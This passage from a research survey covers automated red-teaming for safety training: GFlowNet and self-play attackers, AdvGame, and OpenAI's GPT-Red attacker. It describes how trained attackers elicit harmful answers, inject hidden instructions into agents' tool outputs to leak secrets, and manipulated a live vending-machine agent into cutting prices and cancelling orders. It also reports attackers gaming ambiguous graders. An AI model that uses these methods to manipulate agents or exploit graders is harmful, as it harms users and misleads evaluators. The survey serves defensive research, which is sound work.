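The reward formula probably makes this worse. It averages the logarithm of the score, so one harmless answer can cancel out a harmful one. If two answers to the same prompt score 0.9 and 0.001, their combined score is 0.03, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.45. A prompt that succeeds half the time would be ideal for GRPO, but this attacker gets very little reward for finding it.

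Naturalness can also outweigh success in the reward. Lee and colleagues list three grammatical prompts with almost perfect harm scores. Two scored 57 and 62 points lower than the third on naturalness, on a scale where each point is a factor of about 2.7. An attacker that sampled exactly in proportion to reward would practically never write those two.

The solution is a second stage of training. During the first stage, the program saves every prompt that passes fixed thresholds for harm and naturalness. The second stage fine-tunes the original model, rather than the trained attacker, to imitate the saved prompts. They all count equally, so a 57-point difference in naturalness between two saved prompts no longer matters.

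The second stage adds little time. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, it took about two hours, after a first stage that took nearly 42 hours and saved 9,021 prompts. Against Gemma-2b-it, the second stage raised the success rate from 11.6 to 85.2 percent.

But the second stage needs successful prompts to imitate. When Lee and colleagues tried collecting them with the novelty-reward attacker instead of a GFlowNet, it found none that worked against Llama-2-7b-chat. A GFlowNet could also find none if the target refused more consistently than Llama 2.

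### Do the prompts work on other models?

Lee and colleagues trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, then tested the attackers' prompts on models they had not trained against. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded.

| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, no training | 18.3% | 8.1% | 20.3% | 25.5% |
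| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

The REINFORCE attacker had the highest success rate on its own target, but it wrote almost identical prompts. These prompts also worked on Mistral, but on none of the other nine models in the full test. The two-stage GFlowNet's prompts worked to some extent on all of them. In a separate test, 65 percent of the prompts from an attacker trained against Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded against GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

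The zero success rates for novelty rewards are harder to interpret, because Hong and colleagues had made the method work against a Llama 2 model, and Kwon and colleagues got a 37 percent success rate with it against their Qwen model. The result probably depends a good deal on the judge and on how researchers weight the extra reward terms. Lee and colleagues found it hard to balance variety and success.

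### Training the target on the prompts

The most important question for safety training is whether the prompts make the target safer. Lee and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from each of six attackers and had Gemma-2b-it write refusals to them. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set, then tested every copy against every attacker.

The copies trained on the other five attackers' prompts still failed on 81 to 92 percent of the two-stage GFlowNet's prompts, about as often as the original model. The copy trained on the two-stage prompts failed on 3.8 percent of them and on at most 1.7 percent of any other attacker's prompts.

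Attack prompts seem to need to be both successful and varied to be useful for safety fine-tuning. The REINFORCE attacker's prompts nearly all worked, but they were practically the same prompt. The first-stage GFlowNet's prompts were varied, but only about 120 of the 1,024 worked. Fine-tuning on either set gave no real protection against the two-stage attacker.

The 3.8 percent figure is still a generous estimate of safety, because the test prompts came from the same attacker as the training prompts and the attacker had no chance to adapt to the new target. Scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed, but those benchmarks don't measure over-refusal.

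This fine-tuning was supervised, so it could use attack prompts that succeed every time. GRPO would learn nothing from such prompts, so an attacker that generates prompts for GRPO would instead need a reward that is highest when the target fails about half the time.

### When varied prompts are all about the same thing

Lee and colleagues measure diversity as the average cosine distance between pairs of prompt embeddings. The distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. This measure is easy to compute but can be misleading in several ways.

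The diversity score includes prompts that don't work. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the novelty-reward attacker scored 0.85 with no successful attacks, while the two-stage GFlowNet scored 0.68 with a success rate of 63 percent.

The average distance also hardly rises once there are more than a few kinds of prompt. Suppose an attacker writes $k$ different prompts equally often, and any two are a distance of 1 apart. The average distance is then $1 - 1/k$, which is 0.9 for ten prompts and 0.99 for a hundred. Kwon and colleagues avoid both problems by counting groups of similar successful prompts, although the count depends on how similar two prompts must be to share a group.

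A more serious problem is that prompts can differ in wording and still ask for the same thing. *ROSE* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that kept asking for medical treatment plans. Two of these prompts scored 0.87 and 0.79 on sentence diversity. A later prompt about a different kind of harm scored 0.95, so changing the topic barely raised the score.

Ding and colleagues instead take their embeddings from inside a guard model, which has learned to distinguish kinds of harm, and measure the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbours. By this measure, the two medical prompts scored 0.03 and the new topic scored 0.56. They then tested 10,240 prompts from each of several sources on GPT-4o.

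| Source of prompts | Successful | Sentence diversity | Topic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues' method | 50.4% | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards | 85.7% | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latent-Jailbreak, a published collection | 38.8% | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| JailbreakV-28K, a published collection | 3.9% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

Novelty rewards raised sentence diversity considerably, which is unsurprising because the two measure almost the same thing. They barely changed topic diversity. The published collections covered more topics, but far fewer of their prompts worked.

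Yun and colleagues found the same weakness in GFlowNet attackers. Three of the prompts in their paper ask for a private person's home address or location in different words. They propose sorting prompts into a guard model's categories of harm and measuring how often two prompts fall into different categories. An attacker that wrote 90 percent privacy attacks and 10 percent hate speech would score only 0.18, however varied its wording. This measure also misses some variety, since it treats two very different styles of attack as identical if they aim at the same kind of harm.

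### Why GFlowNet attackers still explore too little

In Kwon and colleagues' comparison, 94 percent of an ordinary GFlowNet attacker's prompts succeeded, but they amounted to only about 18 different attacks. The researchers put part of the blame on $Z$. The attacker has to estimate the total reward of every possible prompt, and a bad estimate distorts every update. Their version compares prompts in pairs, so $Z$ cancels out:

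$$\mathcal{L}(x_1, x_2) = \left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x_1)}{p_\theta(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2$$

It skips pairs with nearly equal rewards, because such small differences may be noise from the target or the judge.

Kwon and colleagues also changed how naturalness affects the reward. Some limit on unnatural prompts is necessary because judges can give gibberish a harm score of 0.2 or 0.3. Without a limit, the attackers ended up producing gibberish and found no successful attacks. Under the new rule, a prompt earns nothing if its least likely tokens are too improbable on average. Otherwise, naturalness does not affect the reward.

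The complete method found 134 different attacks with a success rate of 93 percent. In tests of the separate parts, the new naturalness rule raised the number of different attacks from 14 to 67, comparing pairs raised it to 108, and skipping near-ties raised it to 121. The naturalness rule made the largest proportional difference, although the paper emphasizes removing $Z$ more. This result is consistent with the problem Lee and colleagues noticed in the first stage of their method.

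The additional attacks were useful for safety training. After fine-tuning on the new attacker's prompts, the target failed on 0.03 percent of the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts. When it was fine-tuned on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts instead, it still failed on 22.5 percent of the new attacker's prompts.

### Attacking a target that keeps changing

Yun and colleagues encourage exploration by changing the target model. They train a GFlowNet attacker for a while, then fine-tune the target to refuse the successful prompts found so far, so those prompts stop earning a reward. They also reset the attacker to its original weights and empty its store of prompts. The attacker then has to start again on a target without the weaknesses that were easiest to find.

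Prompt variety grew with each round and levelled off after about five. The extra fine-tuning added only 6 percent to the training time. At the end, the researchers pooled the prompts from all the rounds and used them to fine-tune the original target, because the order of the rounds might bias a model trained on them one after another.

A target fine-tuned on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts failed on 31.28 percent of the new attacker's prompts, while a target fine-tuned on the new attacker's prompts failed on 0.07 percent of the ordinary GFlowNet's. The new attacker's prompts also helped to protect much larger models. Llama-3.3-70B withstood 99.3 percent of attacks after fine-tuning on prompts the new attacker found with a 1.5-billion-parameter target, compared with 70.5 percent after fine-tuning on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts. The test attacks included some from the new attacker, which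 favours the 99.3 percent figure. The ordinary GFlowNet's prompts protected this model no better than prompts written from five examples; after fine-tuning on those, it withstood 71.8 percent of attacks.

An attacker that stops learning can also make a target look much safer than it is. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) updated an attacker and a target against each other for three rounds and kept a copy of each model from every round. The table shows how often the original attacker and the updated one succeeded.

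| Target | Original attacker | Attacker from the same round |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| After round 1 | 16.4% | 59.0% |
| After round 2 | 6.3% | 51.5% |
| After round 3 | 3.1% | 74.0% |

The latest attacker succeeded against the final target about three-quarters of the time. The original attacker, by contrast, rarely succeeded, and the target failed on only 7.0 percent of the project's fixed test set, down from 62.2 percent before training.

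## One model as attacker and defender: Self-RedTeam

The SEAS project trained two separate models, an attacker and a target, against each other. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; first released in June 2025) uses a single model for both roles. In its method, Self-RedTeam, the model rewrites a request as an attack, answers the attack, and learns from the result in both roles. This is self-play, the technique behind programs that became strong at chess and Go by playing against themselves.

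### One round of the game

1. The program draws a harmful or harmless seed prompt from the WildJailbreak training set.
2. The model receives the attacker's instructions, reasons in private and rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should become harder to recognise as harmful, and a harmless one should look suspicious while staying harmless.
3. The same model receives the rewritten prompt as a user request, without the attacker's reasoning. It again reasons in private, then answers.
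4. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, judges whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. The program calculates a reward for each role and updates the shared weights with both.

Only half of the seeds go through the attacker. The other half reach the defender unchanged, so it also practises on plain requests.

The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its answer is harmless, and another depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. The table shows the totals if both amounts are 1.

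| Prompt, as judged | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, no refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless, no refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 0 | 0 |

On an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, refusing everything averages only +1, while a defender that tells the two apart averages +2.

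Both roles also earn a small reward for keeping their reasoning separate from their output. The attacker gains a further faithfulness reward if the rewritten prompt stays in the same category as the seed, harmful or harmless, and loses it otherwise. This keeps the mix of prompts balanced. The check is loose, though, since an attack that replaces one harmful request with a completely different one still passes.

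The training algorithm, REINFORCE++, samples one output per prompt and compares it with the rest of the batch. Self-RedTeam normalises the rewards separately for each role, much as SEAR does for reasoning and answers. Suppose the defender usually wins, so that its answers average +1 and the attacks average −1. An attack that earns 0 is better than the average attack, but its advantage would be zero if it were compared with the overall average of 0. Comparing it only with other attacks gives it a positive advantage. Liu and colleagues found this separation critical for a model that learns from opposite rewards.

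### Why an equilibrium would be safe

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified game. The judge's score $r$ is −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal, and up to 1 for an answer that is both safe and useful. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_A,\; y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

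This is a zero-sum game, because one player's gain is the other's loss. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. According to the theorem, a defender at such an equilibrium answers every possible prompt safely. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the average score to −1. Its equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so the average score at equilibrium is −1.
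3. The defender could refuse everything and score at least 0, whatever the attacker sends.
4. The defender would therefore gain by switching strategy, which contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium.

The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but a language model samples its answers. For sampled answers, the same steps show only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. A defender that answers a prompt perfectly 99.9 percent of the time and dangerously 0.1 percent of the time averages 0.998. If another prompt gives a lower average, the attacker gains nothing by sending this one. The theorem therefore allows rare dangerous answers, which are the hardest failures to train away.

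*MAGIC* (Wen, He et al., 2026) points out that the guarantee holds only on average and proposes a stricter condition, subgame perfect equilibrium. This requires the defender to give the best possible answers to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. The defender can always refuse, and refusing always counts as safe, so a defender that meets this condition never samples an unsafe answer. In practice, however, training can directly improve the defender only on prompts it encounters.

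### From the theorem to the training run

"Safe" in the theorem means the judge scores the answer as safe. If WildGuard misses a harmful answer, the defender can give that answer at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues checked for this by training one model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard. WildGuard scored this model better than the WildGuard-trained version on 8 of 11 measures, so the method's gains are unlikely to come only from exploiting one classifier.

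The theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one (see the paper's Appendix B.1). Self-play can also cycle, with the attacker returning to an old attack once the defender has forgotten how to resist it. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with replay of earlier experience, which could reduce such forgetting.

The rewards for format and faithfulness are separate from the zero-sum score. Appendix B.1 reinterprets them as limits on which strategies each player may use, so that the score stays zero-sum. Training enforces these limits through penalties. The appendix argues that infinitely strong penalties would recover the game with these limits exactly, and that sufficiently strong finite penalties would approximate it.

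According to the appendix, the theorem then applies without any change, but the proof does need a small one. It relies on a defender that refuses everything, while the defender here must not refuse harmless requests. Using a defender that refuses harmful prompts and safely answers harmless ones would repair the proof. The attacker may also have to keep writing some harmless prompts, but it could still lower the average score by sending the badly answered prompt slightly more often.

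The theorem's proof also requires a harmful answer to score lower than a refusal when the judge considers the prompt harmless. Under the actual rewards, both earn 0 if harmlessness and correct refusal count equally, as in the table. The proof therefore works for these rewards only if harmlessness counts for more than correct refusal.

### Typical results and the best ones

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on 14 safety benchmarks. Four were ordinary chat models that already had safety training. The table's first two results columns show the share of adversarial prompts that produced a failure. The next shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered, and the last shows the share of prompts in a test called IFEval on which it followed every formatting instruction.

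| Model | Failures, WildJailbreak | Failures, HarmBench | Harmless prompts answered | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 26.5% → 17.8% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 63.4% → 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 27.8% → 16.1% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 74.3% → 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 13.1% → 6.4% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 80.4% → 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 25.9% → 14.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 77.3% → 69.3% |

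The paper's headline result is that training cut attack success by up to 95 percent. This matches Llama's result on plain harmful requests from one benchmark, where failures fell from 6.3 to 0.3 percent. The average improvement per model was between 33 and 45 percent. Against three methods that adapt their attacks to the model under test, the average improvement was about 31 percent. One of these methods, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded in 62 to 80 percent of cases after training.

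The fifth model was a version of Llama whose refusals had been almost entirely removed. Its failure rate on WildJailbreak fell from 99.1 to 24.0 percent, but it then answered only 80.6 percent of the harmless prompts. General knowledge hardly changed in any of the four ordinary models, but instruction following fell by six to nine points.

Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts would have produced some of the safety gain. The next table breaks down the gain for Qwen2.5-14B. "Imitation" means also training the model on its own earlier answers to harmless requests. The last column measures conversational quality as the share of comparisons with GPT-4o's answers that the model won.

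| Training | Failures, WildJailbreak | Failures, DAN | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with imitation | 50.5% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play with imitation (Self-RedTeam) | 37.2% | 10.6% | 38.1% |
| Self-play, no private reasoning or imitation | 30.8% | 8.2% | 37.7% |

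Self-play alone made the model much safer than defender-only training, but both methods nearly halved its conversational quality. Adding imitation restored the quality but lost some of the safety. With imitation, self-play did no better than defender-only training on DAN, a set of prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona without rules, either for this model or for the other three ordinary models.

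Liu and colleagues report that self-play improves on defender-only training by 17.33 percent when both include imitation. This figure appears to be the average relative change over 11 measures for the 14-billion-parameter model. The average drops to about 9 percent without one measure, on which failures fell from 0.3 percent to zero.

How much private reasoning helps depends on the model. Qwen2.5-14B did well without it, as the last row shows. Without it, Llama answered only 52.8 percent of harmless prompts that look suspicious, compared with 85.2 percent with reasoning and 93.6 percent once the researchers added imitation.

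Self-play also kept the attacker from settling on one approach. Its attacks were 17.8 percent more varied in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The most common tactic accounted for 29.8 percent of attacks under self-play, compared with 86.3 percent against the fixed defender.

### Keeping prompts at the edge of failure

With a fixed set of prompts, the defender fails less often as safety training proceeds, so it has less to learn from. An attacker is rewarded for the defender's rare failures, and its updates make the kind of prompt that causes them more common. The defender then fails more often and has something to learn from again.

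The attacker raises the failure rate and the defender lowers it. A wide range of failure rates is useful, since most groups of eight answers contain both failures and successes at any rate between 10 and 90 percent. REINFORCE++ doesn't use such groups, but it also needs a mix of failures and successes.

This works only if the attacker is strong enough to keep challenging the defender. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained separate attackers and defenders with GRPO. When neither model had prior training for its role, the defender dominated, because blocking weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. Training the attacker first made the defender's rewards vary meaningfully from the start.

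That head start lowered the defender's average failure rate on WildJailbreak from 32.1 to 21.8 percent over three runs. The runs without it varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Training against a larger attacker also helped. Defenders failed on 31.7 percent of the prompts after training against a 7-billion-parameter attacker and 21.2 percent against a 14-billion-parameter one.

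None of these methods uses a reward designed to keep the failure rate near one half, so either the attacker or the defender can still come to win most of the time. In Self-RedTeam, the share of the defender's answers that the judge labeled harmless eventually settled near 100 percent, which left few harmful answers to learn from.

An attacker can also keep succeeding with worse attacks. Over three rounds of *CHASE*, the attack success rate rose from 51 to 76 percent, but the average convincingness score of the successful attacks fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. The attacker could not maintain its success rate while preserving the original intent of the requests.

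### AdvGame: separate models and pairwise judgements

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the attacker and defender should not share weights. They consider a model unsafe as a defender if it can write harmful attacks when prompted to. Their method, AdvGame, trains two models at the same time.

AdvGame also rejects the zero-sum reward. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender write gibberish, which neither refuses well nor helps. In AdvGame, the attacker wins on a harmful seed if the defender complies, and on a harmless seed if the defender deflects the request. The attacker therefore has to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful. A separate check rejects attacks that change the meaning of the seed.

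The training signal comes from comparisons instead of scores. The defender writes two answers to the same attack, and a language model picks the better one. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

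where $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. The attacker learns in the same way from pairs of attacks.

Two safe answers still produce an update, because the judge has to choose one. AdvGame instructs the judge to prefer the answer that better redirects the user to safe, related information. This avoids zero-variance groups, but it doesn't find rare failures. When two refusals are equally good, the choice is mostly noise, much like the small score differences that GRPO magnifies.

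Paulus and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives failure rates, including those for versions of AdvGame with one part changed.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
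| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Samples come from the latest weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The last row refers to AdvGame's sampling from a moving average of each model's recent weights, which made training more stable. This average and the pairwise judge both mattered more than training the attacker to attack, so AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam is weak evidence against sharing weights. No row of the table isolates the effect of sharing weights.

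AdvGame also had far more computing power. Its runs could use 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours, while a Self-RedTeam run took about two to four hours on four GPUs of the same type. AdvGame's judge for the Qwen models had 32 billion parameters, compared with WildGuard's 7 billion.

The results on Llama were less one-sided. AdvGame failed on 42.0 percent of DAN prompts and Self-RedTeam on 32.3 percent, and both answered only about 70 percent of the harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. But AdvGame improved the model's conversational quality, while Self-RedTeam more than halved it. Liu and colleagues had found a much smaller loss with Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues trained their version themselves from the public code, so different settings may explain the larger loss.

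Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest that training the attacker can also make the defender more helpful, though somewhat less safe. They used GRPO with separate attacker and defender models, and gave the attacker a supervised warm-up. A defender trained against the frozen warmed-up attacker failed on 12.7 percent of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts and answered 81.2 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest. A defender trained against an attacker that kept learning failed on 19.8 percent of the harmful prompts but answered 94.5 percent of the harmless requests.

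### What sharing weights does to the attacker

Wen and colleagues argue that the attacker's and defender's opposing goals produce conflicting updates to their shared weights. The clearest sign of interference in Self-RedTeam is that the attacker sometimes refuses to attack. Liu and colleagues found refusals in 25.3 percent of the attacker's outputs on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with at most 0.11 percent on the Qwen models. They attribute this to Llama's tendency to refuse too much. Separate weights don't automatically solve the problem, since Paulus and colleagues had to use a version of Llama without safety training as their attacker.

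Because the attacker and defender share weights, training requires only one model in memory besides the judge. The attacker also starts with the same knowledge as the defender, so the model can search for its own weaknesses. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play for safety from two roles to three.

Because one model plays both roles, anyone who obtains the defender also obtains a trained attacker. A developer who trained two separate models could release only the defender. Liu and colleagues suggest telling the model to refuse requests that resemble the attacker's instructions, checking its inputs and outputs with a classifier, and restricting who can download it.

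## Red-teaming at the scale of a production model: GPT-Red

OpenAI trains its attacker as a separate model and keeps it inside the company. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained the attacker with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of the company's recent production models. They call this the largest documented safety training run.

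### Prompt injection

An AI agent that reads email or browses the web takes in text written by strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in that text, such as one to send private files to an outside address, and the agent obeys as though the user had given it. In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override rules set by the company that runs the service. OpenAI trains its models to resist both by following an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and finally text from tools and web pages.

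Most of the evidence about GPT-Red concerns prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues note that it was trained less on prompts that seek disallowed content, multi-turn attacks, and attacks that use images. Progress against injections may not carry over to dangerous requests, because the two require different judgements. A hidden instruction to change a price or delete a folder might be acceptable if it came from the user, so the agent has to notice the instruction's source. It should also finish the user's task instead of refusing.

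### One round of training

Most of the training environments are converted versions of tasks that OpenAI already used to teach its models skills such as browsing, handling email and coding. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program chooses a task, a defender model and a place to insert the attack, usually the output of one tool call. It gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking a secret key.
2. The attacker sees part of the situation, typically the user's latest message and the original text at the insertion point.
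3. The attacker writes a draft and tests it on the defender. A tool returns the defender's response and the verdicts of judge models, often with the probabilities of the defender's tokens. The attacker can revise and test again until it is satisfied or runs out of time.
4. The program discards these trials and checks the final attack. An attack that breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker could not reach, earns nothing.
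5. The program inserts the final attack and resumes the defender from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. The training algorithm updates both models.

The last run is a new sample, so an attack that worked in one trial out of ten will probably fail when it is scored. The reward therefore favours reliable attacks. The defender trains on the search's final attack rather than on the drafts it resisted, which would have taught it little.

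The two rewards are often not exact opposites, unlike the main rewards in Self-RedTeam. If the defender ignores the injection but does the user's task badly, neither model has fully succeeded. A defender that stopped work whenever it saw suspicious text would lose reward, so training discourages this form of over-refusal.

### Why testing drafts beats drawing more of them

An attacker that tests its drafts in sequence can use each failure to decide what to try next, which it can't do when it draws many attacks independently.

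In one published example, the defender had to protect a four-digit number, and GPT-Red found it by repeatedly narrowing the range. If each answer halves the remaining range, fourteen answers are enough to identify the number with certainty, whereas fourteen independent guesses would find it only about 0.14 percent of the time.

Most attacks do not break down so neatly, but token probabilities can give similar guidance. Suppose revising an attack raises the chance of an unsafe action from one in a million to one in a thousand. The probabilities would show this progress, but a yes-or-no score would not, because the defender would still almost certainly resist.

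Wallace and colleagues compared sequential queries with independent attempts, using an attacker with fixed weights so that training could not affect the comparison. The attacker was an internal OpenAI model trained only to be helpful. The tasks came from IH-Challenge, a dataset of conflicts between higher-priority and lower-priority instructions. For the same number of queries to the defender, the sequential approach succeeded more often, especially when the attacker could make many queries.

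Training then improved the attacker's use of the tool. In a later test, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of queries, and it also tended to make more queries. It learned to write programs that test many variations of a draft at once.

### One defender or many

Wallace and colleagues also used IH-Challenge for controlled training runs with a smaller GPT-5-series model as the defender. They compared three attackers: one with fixed weights, one with fixed weights and the testing tool, and one that trained alongside the defender. The defender became robust fastest, and ended up most robust, against the attacker that was also learning.

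During the run, the attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to block a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, which suggests that the attacker was not just reusing old attacks as the defender forgot how to block them. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did well against the defender it had trained on but worse against others, and it was more likely to settle on a few strategies.

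Attackers that faced a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even when both sides were learning. Suppose instead that an attacker faces three defenders, each vulnerable to a different kind of attack. If it always uses the same kind, it succeeds a third of the time, but if it first identifies the defender, it can succeed nearly every time.

To check whether attackers learn to tailor their attacks to each defender, Wallace and colleagues trained one against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks that worked on each defender against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which fits this idea. But they did not count how many different attacks an attacker found with one defender and with many, as Kwon and colleagues did for GFlowNet attackers, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

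### Scoring attempts to get disallowed content

In the refusal tasks, the attacker steers a conversation towards help that the defender should not give. A judge scores how close the defender's output comes to a maximally harmful answer. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer.

The graded score can distinguish between outputs that a yes-or-no judge would treat alike, such as a vague hint and a detailed plan.

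An attacker could also raise the score without finding a real weakness. For example, it could put harmful material in its own message and ask for a translation. The answer would look very harmful but give the user no new information. One filter therefore rejects attacks that already contain disallowed content and ask only for a superficial change to it. Another rejects attacks that do not resemble a plausible user conversation.

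The direct injection tasks had a similar problem, although simple programs did much of the grading. Attackers learned to exploit ambiguous rules so that reasonable responses counted as violations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a later version of these tasks with clearer grading.

### GPT-Red against people and live systems

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a public competition in which people attacked agents with indirect injections. According to Gray Swan, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack counted only if it made the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user.

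OpenAI recreated the competition's scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the defender. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for people. Part of that lead comes from having a tool to test attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5, which did not have GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the human attackers with a single attempt and did much better once it could query the defender. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

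The researchers also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. In a separate test of ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier tasks but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red continued to make progress.

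### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. For one set of tests, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack succeeded over several trials. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out all the agentic coding tasks and one dataset from each area, such as web search.

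During training, GPT-5.6's robustness (the share of attacks it resisted) rose above 50 percent on all these held-out tests, with a high of 89 percent. The stronger half of the attacks is a harder test than a random sample. But the same attacker wrote both halves, so this test is weaker evidence of robustness to attacks from other sources.

In another exercise, GPT-Red attacked each model from GPT-5.3 onwards in the competition's scenarios. Its average success rate fell with each new model, to below 4 percent for GPT-5.6. Robustness rose from 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 percent for GPT-5.6 on one hard class of direct injections, in which the attacker's text imitates the defender's reasoning.

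These comparisons between models do not show how much of the gain came from GPT-Red, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are several releases apart and differ in many ways besides this training. The system card's results on older sets of known injections show how quickly robustness was changing anyway.

| Attacks resisted | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services, such as email | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
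| Search and function calling | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | not given | 91.0% |

Most of the gain in the first row came with GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues write that attacks from early versions of GPT-Red were first used in training that model, but according to OpenAI's announcement, they were first used with GPT-5.3. If the announcement is right, something else caused the gain at GPT-5.2.

Training a second GPT-5.6 in the same way but without GPT-Red's attacks would settle the question, but Wallace and colleagues report no such run. The rise in robustness during GPT-5.6's training is better evidence than the comparison with GPT-5.1 because it was measured within one model, though that model was also learning other things. The smaller controlled runs give the clearest evidence that training against an attacker that learns works.

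OpenAI reports that the model kept its normal capabilities and did not become robust by refusing legitimate requests. On multi-turn attempts to get disallowed content, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls those results directional rather than definitive, but they are consistent with GPT-Red having had less training on such attacks.

### GPT-5.6 against other people's attacks

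Tests with attacks from elsewhere are much less flattering to GPT-5.6.

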